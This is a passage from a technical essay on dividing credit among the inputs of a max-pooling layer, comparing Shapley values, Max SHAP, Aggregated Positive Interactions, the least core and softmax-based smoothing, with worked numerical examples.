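| 5, 4, 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 0, 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 4, 0, 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0, 4, 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In pool B, the runner-up adds 1 if it comes before the winner and nothing otherwise, so the credits are (4.5, 0.5, 0). In pool C, the 4 again adds 4 or nothing and the 9 adds 9 or 5, so the credits are (7, 2, 0). DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule gives the same credits for these pools.

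### A runway for the largest plane

A pool of 50 positions has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders, too many to list. Economists found a shortcut while studying how airlines should split the cost of a shared runway. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys this work. The runway must be long enough for the largest plane, and smaller planes can use it at no extra cost. The cost of serving a group of airlines is therefore the cost of serving its largest plane, which is the maximum over the group.

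One way to divide the cost of a runway is to cut the runway into segments and split the cost of each segment equally among the airlines whose planes need it. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that this rule, already proposed for airport landing charges, gives exactly the Shapley value. Thomson reports that Baker and Associates had discussed the rule in 1965, and that people often come up with it themselves when they first hear the problem.

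For a pool of non-negative inputs with references of zero, sort the values so that x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ, and set xₙ₊₁ = 0. The first j inputs all reach the step from xⱼ₊₁ up to xⱼ, so they share it equally:

credit of xₖ = (xₖ − xₖ₊₁)/k + (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ₊₂)/(k + 1) + … + xₙ/n

This equals the average over orders because each thin slice of the output is added by the first input to arrive whose value reaches that slice. Later arrivals add nothing to it. If j inputs reach the slice, each is equally likely to arrive before the others, so each adds 1/j of it on average. An input's credit is the sum of its shares in all the slices up to its own value.

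For the pool (5, 4, 2), the calculation has three steps:

1. All three inputs reach 2, so each gets 2/3.
2. The 5 and the 4 share the step from 2 to 4, so each gets 1 more.
3. Only the 5 reaches the step from 4 to 5, so it gets the last 1.

The Shapley values are about (2.67, 1.67, 0.67). RevealCancel gave three different sets of credits for this pool, depending on which pair of inputs the program compared first. The Shapley values don't change with that order because they depend only on the pool's output for each set of inputs.

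The same formula divides credit very differently from the proportional rule in the pool of 50 positions, where one input is 5, one is 4 and the other 48 are 1.

| Inputs | Proportional credit for the group | Shapley credit for the group |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 | 0.44 | 2.52 |
| The 4 | 0.35 | 1.52 |
| The 48 inputs of 1 | 4.21 | 0.96 |

Thomson requires that no group of airlines pay more than its own runway would cost. Without the two larger inputs, the 48 inputs of 1 would produce an output of 1, but the proportional rule gives them 4.21 in total, which breaks this requirement. The Shapley value always meets it for a maximum, because a group gets credit only for slices that its largest member reaches. If the weak inputs are noise, this is an advantage over the proportional rule.

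### Why the winner's lead makes no difference to the loser

The sorted formula for a loser's credit contains only its own value and smaller ones. Raising the winner adds only slices that the loser doesn't reach, so the loser's credit stays the same. The 4 therefore gets 2 whether the winner is 5, 9 or 100, and its credit fails the margin test. The Shapley value passes the other two tests, since the 0 in pool A gets nothing and small changes to the inputs change the credits only slightly, even at a tie.

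The number of larger inputs does matter. In the pool (9, 5, 4), three inputs share the credit up to 4 equally, so the 4 gets 1.33 instead of 2. Repeated values also reduce each input's share. In (5, 4, 4), the winner gets 2.33 and each 4 gets 1.33, so the losers together get more than the winner. Kumar and colleagues object to a similar effect in whole models, where including a redundant copy of a feature changes the credits without changing the predictions. In a max-pooling layer, neighbouring positions often respond to the same pattern, so several losers can share the credit for a broad pattern.

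Any other rule will also fail to respond to the winner's lead if it has a property that Lundberg and Lee consider desirable, which they call consistency. Consistency requires that an input's credit not fall when the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present. In both pool A and pool C, the 4 adds 4 if the winner is absent and nothing if the winner is present. Its credit can't fall when we change A into C or C back into A, so it must be the same in both.

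Therefore, no consistent rule can pass the margin test with the loser's credit alone. The proportional rule violates consistency because it gives the 4 more credit in pool C. Versions with a temperature of 0.5 or less pass the margin test but violate consistency in the opposite direction.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that consistency, completeness and zero credit for missing inputs are not enough to single out the Shapley value, contrary to another claim by Lundberg and Lee. Adding the inputs in one fixed order satisfies all three requirements, and on pool A it gives (5, 0, 0) or (1, 4, 0), depending on the order. We also need to require that interchangeable inputs get equal credit, which rules out favouring one position over another.

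The other runway rules in Thomson's survey don't help either. Here are a few of them, applied to our pools.

| Rule | Pool A | Pool C |
|---|---|---|
| Share each segment equally (Shapley) | (3, 2, 0) | (7, 2, 0) |
| Charge everyone equally, unless a group would pay more than its own runway costs | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (5, 4, 0) |
| Charge in proportion to runway length, with the same limit | (2.78, 2.22, 0) | (6.23, 2.77, 0) |
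| Charge each plane only for what it adds to the next smaller plane's runway | (1, 4, 0) | (5, 4, 0) |

None of them gives the 4 less credit in pool C than in pool A.

### Reading the margin from two credits

The winner and the runner-up share every slice up to the runner-up's value equally, and the winner gets everything above it. Subtracting one credit from the other therefore leaves exactly the margin:

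winner's credit − runner-up's credit = x₁ − x₂

The difference between the two credits is 3 − 2 = 1 in pool A, 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 in pool B and 7 − 2 = 5 in pool C. In the pool of 50 positions, the weak inputs lower both credits by the same amount, so the difference is still 2.52 − 1.52 = 1.

The credits sum to the output, so dividing this difference by their total gives the relative margin, which is 0.2 in pool A and 0.56 in pool C. When the winner is only slightly larger, the two credits are therefore close together relative to their total.

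The identity applies only to the runner-up. In (5, 4, 2), the 2 is 3 below the winner, but its credit is only 2 below the winner's, because the 5 and the 4 split the credit for the step from 2 to 4. We can still recover all the values from the credits, starting with the smallest. Three times the smallest credit is 2, adding twice the gap to the next credit gives 4, and adding the last gap gives 5. For a single pool with references of zero, the credits therefore contain the same information as the values. This makes them less impressive as a way to detect near wins, since anyone with access to the pool could print the values instead.

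Removing one input at a time also revealed the margin but, unlike the Shapley value, couldn't show which loser had come close.

How much this identity means depends partly on whether we accept the Shapley value's axioms. Kumar and colleagues describe an alternative that gives nothing to inputs that never affect the output and divides the rest equally. On our pools, it gives (2.5, 2.5, 0) in both A and B, and (4.5, 4.5, 0) in C, so the margin disappears. This alternative satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable inputs equally, but it violates additivity, which requires the credits for a sum of two functions to equal the sum of the credits for each. We relied on additivity when we added up the shares in the slice argument. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Consistency would also rule out the alternative,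 because it raises the 4's credit from 2.5 in pool A to 4.5 in pool C.

### When the references are not zero

With inputs (5, 4) and reference (0, 3), the Shapley credits are (1.5, 0.5), which still differ by 1. If the winner rises to 9, the credits become (5.5, 0.5), so the loser's credit again doesn't change. Integrated gradients halved the loser's credit in this case, from 0.75 to 0.375.

The identity fails with the reference (4.5, 0). The output rises from 4.5 to 5, so the credits must sum to 0.5. Adding the 4 never changes the output, because the first input is always at least 4.5, so the credits are (0.5, 0). They differ by 0.5, although the margin is 1. A high reference for the losing input can make the difference larger than the margin. With the reference (0, 7), the credits are (0.5, −2.5), which differ by 3.

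The winner's Shapley credit exceeds the runner-up's by exactly x₁ − x₂ if no reference in the pool is larger than the runner-up's value, x₂. The difference between any two inputs' Shapley credits is an average, over sets of the remaining inputs, of the output with only the first of the two present minus the output with only the second present. When no reference is larger than x₂, the output is always x₁ with the winner present and the runner-up absent, and always x₂ the other way round, so every difference in the average is x₁ − x₂. If some reference is larger than x₂, the difference in credit can be smaller or larger than x₁ − x₂.

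The same condition applies when we average over several references. For the references (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which we also used for expected gradients, the average Shapley credits are as follows.

| Pool | Winner | Runner-up | Third input | Winner minus runner-up | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 4, 0) | 1.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| B (5, 1, 0) | 2.72 | −0.28 | −0.44 | 3 | 4 |
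| C (9, 4, 0) | 5.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 5 | 5 |

The identity holds in pools A and C, where the runner-up is above 3, and fails in pool B, where it is below 3. So averaging doesn't guarantee the identity, and someone who sees only the credits can't tell whether the runner-up is above 3.

Replacing the three references with their average, (1, 1, 1), would change the credits in pool A to (2.5, 1.5, 0). These sum to 4 instead of 2 because the maximum of the average reference is 1, while the maximum of each actual reference is 3. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) makes this point for non-linear models in general and recommends computing credits for each reference separately, then averaging them.

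### Max SHAP and Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, call DeepLIFT's rules for individual components "intuitive, but arbitrary". They give the maximum as an example where using the Shapley value instead divides the credit differently, and possibly better.

Their 2017 paper turns this into an algorithm called Max SHAP. Lundberg and Lee sort the inputs and calculate the probability that each one will raise the maximum above each of the others. We can work out these probabilities for references of zero. Suppose the input ranked k arrives when the largest input already present is the one ranked l. Then, among the l largest inputs, the one ranked l must have arrived first and the one ranked k second, which has a probability of 1/(l(l − 1)). With probability 1/n, the input ranked k arrives before all the others and adds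 its full value. Its credit is therefore

xₖ/n + Σ (xₖ − xₗ) / (l(l − 1)), summed over l from k + 1 to n

For the 5 in pool A, this is 5/3 + 1/2 + 5/6 = 3, as before.

Going through every pair of M inputs takes a number of operations proportional to M², compared with M × 2ᴹ for going through every set of inputs. For a 2 by 2 pool, M² is 16 and M × 2ᴹ is 64. For 50 positions, they are 2,500 and about 6 × 10¹⁶. When the references are zero, the runway formula takes even fewer operations, because after sorting the inputs we can compute each credit by adding one term to the next smaller input's credit.

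Max SHAP applies to a single maximum. To use it in a network, Lundberg and Lee propose Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for simple components and passes them backward with DeepLIFT's chain rule. With Shapley credits, the multipliers in pool A are 3/5 for the 5 and 2/4 for the 4. In the earlier example where pool A receives 10 points from the layers above, its inputs get (6, 4, 0). A pixel that feeds only the 4 can now receive credit, though it got none under winner-take-all.

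The proposal has had little effect on the software people use. SHAP's older TensorFlow code uses a different rule for pooling layers, and the 2021 version of DeepSHAP that Chen and colleagues describe uses DeepLIFT's Rescale rule inside neural networks. They also acknowledge that passing credit through layers doesn't guarantee the properties that justify Shapley values.

*DeepCSHAP* (Eilers and Jiang, 2024) extends Max SHAP to networks that compute with complex numbers, which engineers use for data such as MRI scans and radar images. Complex numbers have no natural order, so these networks usually select the value with the largest magnitude. Their algorithm allows any reference and also takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the pool's size, once the inputs are sorted.

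When a pool selects among complex values by magnitude, the margin identity still holds, but the difference between the credits no longer measures how close the loser came to being selected. For example, a pool might hold the values 3 + 4i and 4, which have magnitudes of 5 and 4. Their Shapley credits are 1 + 4i and 2, which differ by −1 + 4i, just as the values do. This difference has a magnitude of about 4.1, even though the winner's magnitude is only 1 larger than the loser's, because the two values point in different directions in the complex plane.

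In Eilers and Jiang's experiments, their method was better than several gradient-based methods at finding which pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3. The network had max-pooling layers, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the pooling rule and the rules for other layers.

### Dividing five dollars

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit for a maximum as the Shapley value does. They asked 52 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide the credit for the $5 profit in the story of the three men in the quiz. They then compared the most common answer with the results of three attribution methods, assuming that a good explanation should agree with those given by people who understand the model.

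They report much stronger agreement with the Shapley value, which gives the men $3, $2 and $0, than with DeepLIFT or LIME. DeepLIFT's 2016 rule gives the whole $5 to the first man. LIME switches inputs on and off in many combinations and fits a linear model to the outputs, usually giving more weight to combinations close to the original input.

For pool A, equal weights on all combinations produce a fitted model that gives the inputs 3, 2 and 0 but adds a constant of 1, so the total is 6 instead of 5. As we put more weight on combinations close to the full pool, the inputs' scores move toward (1, 0, 0), the scores from removing one input at a time. Lundberg and Lee derive weights that always give the Shapley values. These include infinite weight on the empty and full pools, which forces the constant to 0 and the total to 5.

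The study is reasonable evidence against giving the second man nothing. It is weak evidence for the Shapley value, because people divided only one profit. The proportional rule would give the men $2.78, $2.22 and $0, so anyone who rounded to whole dollars would give the same answer under both rules. The study also can't show whether people care about the margin. To test that, another group would need to divide $9 among men with scores of 9, 4 and 0. The second man should still get $2 if people follow the Shapley value, but less than he did in the original story if they think a narrow loss deserves more than a wide one.

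### Is a fair share an explanation?

Someone dividing a profit has to decide what each man deserves, but someone explaining an output may be asking a different question. Kumar and colleagues argue that, in general, the problem the Shapley value solves doesn't match the purposes for which people want explanations, though they don't discuss the quiz study. They draw on research in philosophy and psychology to say that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and select the causes relevant to that contrast.

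Which inputs explain pool A's output depends on what we compare that output with. The 5 explains why the output is 5 rather than 4. Both inputs help explain why it is 5 rather than 0, because either one alone would have prevented an output of 0. The 4 adds 4 in half of the orders and nothing in the other half, so its credit of 2 averages the answers to different questions and is not the amount it adds in any order. Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging over all these comparisons is a sensible way to summarize them.

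An example from the philosopher Peter Lipton illustrates selection. A beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary when the other would have had the same effect. A comparable explanation of a high output in pool A might be that the filter's pattern appeared somewhere in the window. That could be more useful than dividing the credit between two positions, particularly if the designer chose max-pooling so that the exact position wouldn't matter.

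Max pooling differs from sharing the cost of a runway in two ways. Every plane uses the first stretch of the runway, so it makes sense for a small plane to help pay for it, whereas the pooling layer copies the 5 and discards the 4. The rule that no group should pay more than its own runway would cost also makes sense for airlines, because they could in principle leave and build one. Feature-map values can't leave, so we need another reason to apply the rule to them, such as to keep weak inputs from taking most of the credit.

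*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) raises a related objection, arguing that an explanation should leave out some sets of inputs, even though game theory accepts every group of players. In pool A, the 4 gets all its credit from cases where it is present and the 5 is absent. Such a case might not correspond to any real image, because two neighbouring positions of a 3 by 3 filter share six of their nine pixels. This matters less for a single pool than for a whole network, because we know exactly what a maximum does with the values (0, 4, 0).

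The 4's credit of 2 is also a poor guide to how changing that input would affect the output. Removing the 4 leaves the output unchanged, and so does raising it by up to 1. Kumar and colleagues criticize Shapley values in general because a positive credit doesn't mean that raising the input will raise the output.

The credits have a precise meaning, and a user who knows it can recover the margin, but many users may not know it. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's results represent but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for use. Spotting a near win takes even more understanding, because the user has to know to subtract one credit from another and to check that the references are low enough for the subtraction to work.

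## Does making credit sum to the output understate the losers?

The Shapley value gives the 4 in pool A a credit of 2, although the pool would output 4 if that input were the only one present. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) argue in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* that low credits like this are a distortion caused by completeness, the requirement that credits sum to the output. Completeness does take any credit for a loser out of the winner's share. But it doesn't explain the odd ranking in their main example, and their alternative, which drops completeness, just returns the input values on a single pool.

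### Why rivals lower each other's worth

The interaction of two inputs i and j is the amount by which the presence of one changes what the other adds. If T is the set of inputs already present and v(T) is the output with only those inputs, the interaction is

I(i, j) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

For the 5 and the 4 in pool A, with nothing else present, this is 5 − 5 − 4 + 0 = −4.

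In a sum, every interaction is zero. In a maximum with references of zero, no interaction is positive. Let m be the largest value in T. Adding both inputs gives the same output as adding only the larger one, so those two terms cancel and leave

I(i, j) = −max(0, smaller of the two values − m)

The same holds for other references as long as neither input is below its reference value. If one input rises from its reference value while the other falls, the interaction can be positive. For inputs (5, 1) with the reference (0, 7), it is 5 − 7 − 1 + 7 = 4, because raising the first input to 5 changes the output only after the second has dropped from 7 to 1.

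Chang and colleagues prove that an input's Shapley value equals what it adds by itself plus a weighted sum of its interactions. In pool A, the interaction between the 5 and the 4 is −4, and half is assigned to each input, so the credits are 5 − 2 = 3 and 4 − 2 = 2. In pool C, the interaction is again −4, since it depends only on the smaller value, and the credits are 9 − 2 = 7 and 4 − 2 = 2.

### The 7 that earns less than a 4

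The main example of Chang and colleagues is a small function that adds two maxima:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

Each x is 1 if the input is present and 0 if absent. In their slides, Chang and colleagues draw this as two max-pooling windows, (1, 1, 1, 4) and (6, 6, 6, 7), with a total output of 4 + 7 = 11.

The runway rule gives the Shapley values. In (6, 6, 6, 7), all four inputs share the step from 0 to 6, getting 1.5 each, and the 7 also gets the last point, for a total of 2.5, or 10/4. In (1, 1, 1, 4), the inputs share the first point, getting 0.25 each, and the 4 also gets the other 3 points, for a total of 3.25, or 13/4. The input that produced 7 of the 11 points therefore gets less credit than the one that produced 4.

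Chang and colleagues trace this to an assumption from game theory. They show that a game has no negative interactions exactly when it is convex, which means that players add at least as much to a large group as to a small one. In a convex game every player has a reason to join, so it makes sense to divide what the whole group earns. A maximum isn't convex. In pool A, no division of the output gives both the 5 and the 4 as much credit as each would get alone. Chang and colleagues conclude that requiring credit to sum to a fixed total undervalues inputs whose roles overlap.

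As with the runway, an argument from what rational players would accept is weak when applied to feature-map values. The better objection is that the 7 ranks below the 4.

### Keeping only the positive interactions

Chang and colleagues propose an alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API). It uses their formula for the Shapley value but replaces every negative interaction with zero. A convex game has no negative interactions, so its API equals its Shapley value.

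For a maximum with references of zero, API drops all the nonzero interactions and keeps only what each input adds by itself. Chang and colleagues report that the 7 and the 4 get credits of 7 and 4. By the same formula, each 6 gets 6 and each 1 gets 1, so the credits sum to 32, while the output is 11.

| Pool | API credits | Sum of credits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4, 0) | 9 | 5 |
| B | (5, 1, 0) | 6 | 5 |
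| C | (9, 4, 0) | 13 | 9 |

API passes the presence and tie tests but fails the margin test, because it gives the 4 a credit of 4 in both A and C. Chang and colleagues also try softer versions that shrink negative interactions instead of removing them, but these can't pass the margin test either. The 4 adds the same amount by itself and has the same interactions in both pools, so any formula built from those numbers gives it the same credit.

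On a single pool, then, API adds no information beyond the activations themselves. It can add information when other layers follow, because it converts the activations into points of the final output. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(p − 3), where p is the output of pool A. The final output is 2, and API gives 2 to the 5 and 1 to the 4. A loser of 2.9 would get nothing, because it is below the threshold of 3 and couldn't have produced any output by itself.

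But the conversion depends on the sign of the next layer's weight. If that layer subtracts p from the score, the interaction of the 5 and the 4 becomes +4, and API keeps it. The credits are then −3 and −2, which are the Shapley values negated. So the 4 gets a credit of 4 when its pool raises the score and −2 when its pool lowers the score by the same amount. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that removing all negative interactions could misrepresent some inputs where decreases in the output matter, as in regression.

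### Is completeness to blame?

Two other rules help separate completeness from the ranking of the 7. The winner-take-all rule satisfies completeness and still gives 7 and 4 to the two winners. The Banzhaf value, which doesn't satisfy completeness, averages what an input adds to each set of other inputs, weighting every set equally. It is a semivalue. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes semivalues as the family that remains when we give up completeness but keep the other standard axioms for the Shapley value.

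| Rule | The 7 | Each 6 | The 4 | Each 1 | Sum of credits | Inputs needed to reach 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Shapley | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 11 | 2 |
| Banzhaf | 1.75 | 0.75 | 3.13 | 0.13 | 7.5 | 2 |
| API | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 32 | 5 |

Giving up completeness in this way lowers the 7's credit, because seven of the eight possible sets of its rivals contain a 6, and in those cases the 7 adds only 1. The low credit comes from averaging over cases where a rival is present, which both the Shapley and Banzhaf values do.

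Li and colleagues note that people often regard completeness as a redundant normalization when only the ranking matters. They also cite experiments by Kwon and Zou in which it was unnecessary and even unfavourable. But API changes the ranking as well as the scale of the Shapley values, putting the three 6s ahead of the 4. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding inputs in order of credit. Under the Shapley value we add the 4 and then the 7, which already brings the output to 11, while under API we add the 7 and all three 6s before the 4.

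### Experiments on trained networks

Chang and colleagues tested API on two image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet50, and on BERT, a language model used to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They divided each image into 400 patches and credited these patches, not the inputs of pools. They sampled 100 random orders for images and 300 for text, and estimated interactions from changes in the gradient to save time. API is still slow, taking about three minutes on one GPU for 30 orders, which were enough for stable results on an image.

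VGG19 is the most relevant to pooling because it has five max-pooling layers. Its Shapley heatmaps were diffuse, while API highlighted the eyes, nose and front paws of a red panda and the wheels and windows of a sports car. Chang and colleagues attribute the diffuse maps to negative interactions between neighbouring inputs in the pooling layers. That is plausible, but these heatmaps don't separate the effect of pooling from that of the other layers.

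Their small example only partly supports the explanation. Within the pool (6, 6, 6, 7), API spreads credit more evenly than the Shapley value does, with the 7 getting 28% of the pool's credit instead of 36%. But the whole pool gets 78% of all the credit under API and 64% under the Shapley value. API could therefore brighten a region with many strong responses without singling out the winners inside it.

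ResNet50 has only one max-pooling layer, near the input, so results on it are much weaker evidence about pooling. The ResNet50 comparison included integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with the weighted linear fit that Lundberg and Lee derived. One test measured the classifier's score after adding the 30% of patches with the most credit, and another after removing the 30% with the least. Chang and colleagues report better results for API but say that KernelSHAP sometimes scores higher, possibly because of errors in their gradient estimates. They object that KernelSHAP still gives credit to irrelevant regions.

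A further test counted how many patches, added in order of credit, it took to reproduce the classifier's original probabilities almost exactly.

| Method | Average number of patches, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 343 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 282 |
| KernelSHAP | 272 |
| API | 203 |

This is the best numerical evidence for API, which used 25% fewer patches than KernelSHAP. But the improvement is hard to credit to API's treatment of maxima, because the same kind of test on the two-pool example favours the Shapley value, which uses two inputs where API uses five. The advantage on photographs probably comes from other parts of the network, where inputs reinforce each other or the output saturates.

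In one negative review, API highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", while the Shapley value's top 20% of words included only "hardly be" from it. This may show that API recovers words with overlapping roles, but it isn't evidence about max pooling, because the model, BERT, has no max-pooling layers.

### What a common total is for

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) defends completeness as the critical property of an attribution because it ties the credits to the quantity we want to explain. The paper gives much less weight to the other arguments for the Shapley value. For pooling, giving up completeness causes a practical problem when we compare pools. The pools (5, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5) both output 5, so under any complete rule each pool's credits would sum to 5, but their API credits sum to 5 and 15. Because a pixel's credit adds up contributions from many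 pools, a broad pattern could look three times as important as a sharp one with the same effect on the score.

A defender of API can answer that its credits still have units. In pool A, a credit of 4 means that the pool would output 4 if it contained only that input. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) also suggests that completeness suits linear models with independent inputs better than it suits the study of complex interactions. The point about units holds for one pool, but in a whole network, an API credit combines what a patch does by itself with an average of its positive interactions, and the result needn't match the effect of any particular change to the image.

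*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) raises a different concern, that a fixed total can make rankings unstable because raising one input's credit lowers another's. If two credits have a fixed sum and equal variances, their difference has twice the variance it would have if they varied independently. This doesn't favour API on pool A, because the winner's credit exceeds the runner-up's by the margin under both methods (3 − 2 or 5 − 4), so noise in the inputs disturbs both gaps equally.

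### Too little credit or too much?

*MinShap* (2026) makes the opposite complaint about Shapley values, that they can be positive for an input that is redundant given the others. This is a problem for anyone deciding which inputs to discard. The 4 in pool A is redundant in this sense, and API doubles its credit.

*Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) studies image regions that help a classifier when little else is visible but hurt it when the rest of the image is visible. In a photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a large part of the image lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80, yet the fire's Shapley credit was 3.60. API would give the fire at least as much credit, because replacing negative interactions with zero can never lower a credit. A single pool with references of zero can't contain such a region, since adding an input never lowers the pool's maximum.

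Nagarajan and colleagues classify API as one of the modified Shapley values that still average over contexts. They prefer the least core, which keeps completeness. For every group of inputs, it compares the group's credit with what the group would produce alone, and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. The least core gave the fire 0.85.

On pool A, the least core gives (3, 2, 0), so the 5 and the 4 each get 2 less than they could produce alone. On pool C, it gives (7, 2, 0). Both results match the Shapley values, so the 4's credit still doesn't change with the margin.

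The two-pool example has several least-core solutions. Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026) show in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* that the choice between such solutions can change an explanation considerably. In this example, though, the 7 gets less credit than the 4 whichever solution is chosen, since the 7 gets at most 2.75 and the 4 gets at least 3.

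## Can a smoothed maximum show how close the contest was?

A maximum has a gradient of zero for every loser. If we replace it with a smooth approximation, every input has some effect on the output, and a loser's effect shrinks as it falls further behind the winner. With one common amount of smoothing, the 4 gets about 27% of the credit in pool A and less than 1% in pool C. But these percentages depend on the amount of smoothing, and we can't determine what amount to use from the pool's values.

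### The log-sum-exp function

The usual smooth stand-in for the maximum of x₁, …, xₙ is the log-sum-exp function:

S(x) = (1/β) × log(exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ))

The largest input dominates the sum because exponentials grow quickly. S is never smaller than the maximum and exceeds it by at most (log n)/β, so increasing the sharpness β brings S closer to the maximum. With β = 1, S is 5.32 for pool A and 9.01 for pool C.

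To get the gradient, we differentiate the logarithm and then the exponential inside it. The factors of β cancel, which leaves

pᵢ = exp(βxᵢ) / (exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ))

These are the softmax weights. They are all positive and sum to 1, so we can use them to divide a pool's credit. The last column below shows the pool's actual output divided this way.

| Pool | Softmax weights, β = 1 | Credits |
|---|---|---|
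| A (5, 4, 0) | (0.73, 0.27, 0.005) | (3.64, 1.34, 0.02) |
| B (5, 1, 0) | (0.976, 0.018, 0.007) | (4.88, 0.09, 0.03) |
| C (9, 4, 0) | (0.993, 0.007, 0.0001) | (8.94, 0.06, 0.001) |

When we divide one weight by another, the sum in the denominator cancels. For the winner and any loser, this gives

log(winner's weight / loser's weight) = β × margin

In pool A, the logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is 1, and in pool C the logarithm of 0.993/0.007 is 5. The loser's own softmax weight also falls when the winner pulls ahead, whereas with the Shapley value we had to subtract one credit from another to find the margin. The weights therefore pass the margin test, and they pass the presence test on pool A. They also pass the tie test, since moving from (5, 4.99, 0) to (5, 5.01, 0) raises the second input's weight only from 0.496 to 0.501.

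The credits pass the margin test only if β is high enough. With β = 0.2, the 4 gets 1.87 in pool A and 2.16 in pool C, because the total credit rises faster than the 4's share falls, as it did under the proportional rule.

A second weakness is that the weights depend only on differences between inputs. In a pool of two, a 0 that loses to a 1 gets the same weight as a 4 that loses to a 5, although the filter behind the 0 detected nothing. The 0 in pool A gets a low weight because it is far below the maximum, and it would get much more if the maximum were small. Multiplying each weight by its input fixes this. When the products are scaled to sum to the output, the credits are (3.86, 1.14, 0) in pool A and (8.97, 0.03, 0) in pool C.

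Smoothing also changes the credit that integrated gradients gives the loser. With a reference of zero, the method gave the 4 no credit for the ordinary maximum in pool A or pool C. Applied to S with β = 1, it gives the 4 about 1.36 in pool A and 0.47 in pool C. These credits still satisfy completeness, but each pool's credits now add up to the change in S, which is 4.22 in pool A, instead of the change in the maximum, which is 5.

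### Max-take-most

In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) use softmax weights to redistribute relevance in layer-wise relevance propagation. If a pool has relevance R, input i receives pᵢ × R, where pᵢ is its softmax weight. They call this "max-take-most" redistribution. It conserves relevance because the weights sum to 1.

The rule comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its gradient at a reference point times the distance from that point. The derivation for pool A with β = 1 follows.

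1. Subtract the same amount t from every input. This multiplies every exponential by exp(−t), so S falls by exactly t and the softmax weights stay the same.
2. Choose t so that S reaches zero. This takes t = 5.32, and the reference is (−0.32, −1.32, −5.32).
3. Multiply each input's distance from its reference, 5.32, by its gradient at the reference. The results are 5.32 times the softmax weights, and they sum to S.

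The expansion is exact because S is linear along this line. The reference is odd for a pool that follows a ReLU, since a ReLU can't output −5.32. The 0 gets a little credit because the derivation treats it as having risen from that value. The loser's share comes entirely from the smoothing, not from the choice of line, since the ordinary maximum along the same line would still give the winner all the credit.

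Kauffmann and colleagues built the rule to explain why a clustering algorithm assigns a point to one cluster and not another. In k-means clustering, a point belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. For each rival cluster, they take the squared distance from the point to the rival's centre and subtract the squared distance to the centre of the cluster being explained. They show that the log-odds of belonging to that cluster equal β times a smooth minimum of these differences over all rivals. The rule then sends most of the relevance to the closest rivals. For a handwritten 3, one important rival was the cluster for 5, and the relevance sent through it highlighted the top of the digit.

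In this setting, we want to identify the runner-up cluster because it is the one the point was nearly assigned to. The smooth minimum is also part of the soft clustering model being explained. A max-pooling layer computes an ordinary maximum, so using the same rule there requires further justification.

### The chance of winning under noise

Noise provides one such argument. Suppose we add random noise to each input of a pool, take the maximum, and average the result over many draws of the noise. In each draw, the gradient is 1 for whichever input wins and 0 for the others. The gradient of the average is therefore the fraction of draws that each input wins:

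gradient of the expected maximum = each input's probability of winning

In *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (2020), Berthet, Blondel and colleagues prove a general version that also covers problems such as ranking and finding shortest paths. They wanted to train networks that make discrete choices, where ordinary gradients are zero or undefined.

If two inputs have independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the difference between their noise terms has a standard deviation of σ√2. A loser that is behind by m wins when its noise exceeds the winner's by more than m. This happens with probability Φ(−m/(σ√2)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 1, this gives the earlier figures of 24% for the 4 in pool A and 0.02% for the 4 in pool C.

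If the noise instead follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve used to model extreme values, each input's probability of winning is exactly its softmax weight. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the proof and shows that a noise scale of σ corresponds to β = 1/σ. For two inputs, the result follows because the difference of two Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution and exceeds m with probability 1/(1 + exp(m/σ)). The expected maximum is then the log-sum-exp function, plus a constant if the noise has a nonzero mean.

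The softmax weight of 0.27 is how often the 4 would beat the 5 under Gumbel noise of scale 1. That frequency depends on the type of noise, especially when the margin is wide. The last column below uses a scale that matches the Gaussian result at a margin of 1.

| Margin of the loser | Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | Gumbel noise, σ = 1 | Gumbel noise, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
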